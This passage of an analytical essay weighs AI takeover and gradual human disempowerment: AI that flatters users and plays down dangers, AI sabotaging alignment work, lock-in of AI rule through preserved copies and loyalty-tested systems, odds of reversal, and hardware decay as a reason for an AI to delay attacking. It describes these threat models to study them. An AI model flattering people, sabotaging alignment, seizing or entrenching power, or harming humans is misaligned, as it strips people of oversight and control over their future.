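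A gradual loss of influence may also require AI that stays only partly aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that badly misaligned AI would probably seize power sooner, while well-aligned AI would help people keep it. The gradual scenario is most plausible with AI that doesn't seek power but flatters people or plays down long-term dangers. Partial alignment might not last, since companies would have millions of AI systems working on alignment. If the systems were honest enough to make progress, each generation could help to align the next one better. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover rather than a gradual loss of influence.

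But people might choose not to fix the problem. The same notes describe a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models for particular customers. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and says little about where society is heading. A few pay for more truthful systems, but others dismiss warnings as an attack on their way of life. The author found this version more convincing than expected. The scenario depends on demand for comforting AI staying strong even when the harms become serious.

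Kulveit and colleagues also assume that institutions already serve people fairly well, which is open to doubt. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Public understanding may also be weakening. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and AI can't have contributed much to that rise.

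A weaker starting point would make a loss of influence harder to stop, because people who find it hard to follow public affairs would be slower to notice it and weak institutions would be slower to respond. But Americans did nearly all of their country's work between 1981 and 2002, and this apparently gave most of them little say over policy. The need for workers may therefore protect people's influence over policy less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. It could still protect more basic things, such as food and physical safety, and losing those would be far worse.

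One defender of the paper on LessWrong agreed that the world is already highly dysfunctional and expected AI to make it worse. Greenblatt answered that corruption and inequality mostly move power from some people to others, and asked how they would move it to anything nonhuman. The paper gives no detailed example of such a shift, and its critics have reasonably asked for one.

### What would make a loss permanent

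Humans can depend heavily on AI without being locked out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore human influence, whether that influence was lost gradually or in a sudden takeover.

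*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To regain it, people would have to know what was happening, decide what they wanted and have enough power to achieve it. The paper adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Thousands of competing systems might make the economy impossible for anyone to steer, so there would be no ruler to overthrow.

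Competition between major powers could keep humans from regaining control even if everyone disliked the result. Suppose each of five powers independently has a 10% chance each year of being willing to put humans back in charge. If any one of them could do it alone, the chance of it happening somewhere would be 41% a year, but if all five had to act at once, it would be 1 in 100,000. A treaty or a scare that affected all five could greatly raise that chance, so competition would make a loss hard to reverse, but not permanent.

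A single dominant AI could try to make its rule permanent. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to fix an institution's goals for an extremely long time. *What is lock-in?* quotes a definition that counts a feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. By this definition, an AI could also lock in a constitution that protects human rights, so lock-in does not always mean lock-out.

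Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AI system does not have to die, and it can store its goals as digital information, which computers can copy exactly. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a year. Once a year it compares them and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The chance that at least two are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With nine copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 80 million, which adds up to just over 1% in a million years.

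Preserving a text exactly doesn't settle how to apply it. Courts have disagreed about the American constitution for over two centuries, even though its wording has survived intact. Finnveden and colleagues answer that whole minds could be preserved as well as written rules. If the founders' wishes were later unclear, the system in charge could restart an unaltered copy of the original mind and ask it. It could also staff its government with systems it had tested for loyalty, so that it wouldn't depend on human officials and soldiers, who have brought down many human regimes.

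According to the summary of *AGI and lock-in*, such an institution could, with high probability, competently pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim is about what the technology would allow, and it assumes the institution starts with enough power to defend itself against everyone else. It therefore supports permanence much more strongly after a complete takeover than after a gradual loss in which many systems still compete.

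The AI must also have stable goals to preserve. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel 2021) makes the argument conditional on this. An AI that came out of training with conflicting goals might disagree with its copies about which ones to keep. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest points of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and lock-in* is much more thorough, but nobody can test predictions about the next million years.

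The philosopher Will MacAskill argues more broadly in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that early events could shape the very long run even if nobody builds an institution to last forever. Leaders who never aged could hold power indefinitely, people or AI systems could design successors that share their values, and whoever settled other star systems first might be able to defend them. On this view, humans could lose influence over the far future without any one regime surviving that long.

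### The arithmetic of reversal

Even a small yearly chance of reversal adds up. If it is r, the chance that a loss lasts n years is:

P(lasts n years) = (1 − r)^n

| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

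If a loss of human influence has a 1% chance of being reversed each year, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. The yearly chance of reversal would have to be about 0.07% for the loss to have an even chance of lasting that long, and below one in a million for it to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No human government has been nearly that stable, so critics have good reason to doubt casual uses of "permanent".

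However, the yearly chance of reversal probably wouldn't stay the same. A new regime is usually most vulnerable at the start, before it has dealt with its enemies. If the chance of reversal begins at 1% a year and halves every century, the loss has a 13% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and almost the same chance of lasting forever. The chance of a permanent loss therefore depends on whether the risk keeps falling, which a table of constant rates leaves out.

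Uncertainty about the yearly chance of reversal also makes long survival more likely. Suppose an AI regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1% chance of reversal each year, or sturdy, with a 0.001% chance. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is almost 50%, because a sturdy regime would almost certainly survive that long. A forecaster who used the average yearly rate of about 0.5% would put the chance below 1%. The short average lifetime of human regimes is therefore weak evidence against permanence if AI could make a quite different kind of regime.

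### Drift, conflict and decay

An AI regime would have to stay stable while remaining able to learn. Exact copies of an old system would keep its goals but might handle new problems badly. If the regime instead built smarter successors, it would face its own alignment problem, because it would have to make sure they shared its goals. Agent-4 solves this problem once, when it designs Agent-5. A regime that replaced itself every ten years would have to solve it 100 times in 1,000 years. With a 99% chance of success each time, it would have only about a 37% chance of succeeding all 100 times.

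Copies could also come into conflict over which of them should be in charge. If they spread to other stars, these conflicts would be harder to manage because messages would take years to arrive. A careful regime could limit this danger by refusing to expand or by giving distant copies little freedom, but it would then grow less.

Machines also wear out. If an AI killed everyone before it had automated the economy, electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and most data centres would then stop.

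A small remnant of the AI systems might last much longer, though. For example, an AI as capable as a brilliant engineer might run on a chip powered directly by a solar panel and control two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the robots could collect more panels, chips and spare parts from empty buildings. If the world had 100 million usable chips and 10% failed each year, about 500,000 would remain after 50 years. If the robots kept the chips cool and clean and only 3% failed each year, about 22 million would remain.

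The AI would have to learn to make new chips before the old ones ran out. It would not need to rebuild today's industry, which has to make chips cheaply and in huge numbers. Electron beams can draw very fine circuits with much simpler equipment. They are too slow for most commercial production, but an AI with decades to spare and no competitors might accept that. It could still fail because it lacked some crucial material or skill, or because its robots broke before they had built replacements. Hardware decay therefore gives an AI a reason to wait before attacking, but it does not guarantee that the AI's rule would end if it attacked sooner.

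### Who would get the power back

If one AI overthrows another, people may still have no influence. Rivals, drift and internal conflict are good reasons to expect any particular AI's rule to be temporary, but weaker reasons to expect the same of a lock-out, which could continue through a long series of AI regimes even if none lasted more than a century.

If AI regimes fall at a rate of 1% a year and one in ten of those falls returns power to humans, the chance that the lock-out ends in any given year is 0.1%. People would have about a 10% chance of regaining power within a century and a 63% chance within 1,000 years, provided they survived and remained able to govern. If there were a separate 0.5% chance each year that they died out or permanently lost that ability, their chance of ever regaining power would be about 17%.

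Japan's emperors kept their title through almost 700 years of rule by military governments. In 1868 the last of those governments fell and the victors announced that the emperor would rule again, but a small group of statesmen made most of the decisions. They found the emperor's name useful, and they had the army and the administrative skill that he lacked. Humans who had spent centuries under AI rule might similarly regain power only in name when that rule collapsed. They would be more likely to regain real power if some of them still knew how to run power stations, grow food and organise a government without AI.
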